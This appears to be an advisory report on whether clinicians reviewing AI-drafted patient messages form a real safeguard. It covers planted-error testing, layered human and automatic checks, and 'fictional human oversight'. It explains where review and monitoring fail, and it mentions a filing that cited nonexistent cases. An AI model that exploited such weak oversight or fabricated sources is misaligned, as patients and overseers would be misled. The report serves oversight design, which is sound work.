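The simplest remedy is to give each clinician fewer drafts and use planted errors to check that this helps. Another way to reduce the load is to choose an AI system that needs less checking, though buyers who compare only accuracy can miss this difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

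Better evidence may help if clinicians use it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer interface hardly improved accuracy, so the director should test any new interface before relying on it, and do the same with prompts that ask reviewers to stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people who used AI to write. Participants judged the AI's work most accurately when the prompt concerned its assumptions. Those who got a "what if" prompt did worse than those who got no prompt.

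The director can also add a second check. If clinicians catch 50% of errors and an automatic check catches 60%, together they miss 20% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% when the automatic check catches everything the clinicians catch. The director can run the check on the 120 planted drafts to see which case is closer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different AI models caught surprisingly different errors, which is a reason to try more than one. However, Anthropic's testers caught very little of what its automatic check had missed.

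Adding a second reviewer does not always help. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which a lawyer's filing cited nonexistent cases. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later overturned. Each reader may have assumed that someone else had checked the citations. Two reviewers should therefore work separately, and neither should see the other's decision before making their own.

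If none of this works, the organisation should stop counting human review as a safeguard. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls review "fictional human oversight" when it exists formally but the reviewers lack the time, evidence, authority or incentive to judge for themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. Keeping such a review in the safety plan is worse than having none, because managers may rely on it and let the AI do riskier work.

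The medical practices would ask which messages the AI could safely answer if nobody read its drafts. It might handle appointment times and directions to the clinic. Clinicians would write replies about medicines themselves until the AI made few enough errors to be safe without review, or until a new way of reviewing its drafts passed the same tests. They could still read the other drafts for tone, but the director would no longer tell patients or regulators that this reading makes the medical advice safe.
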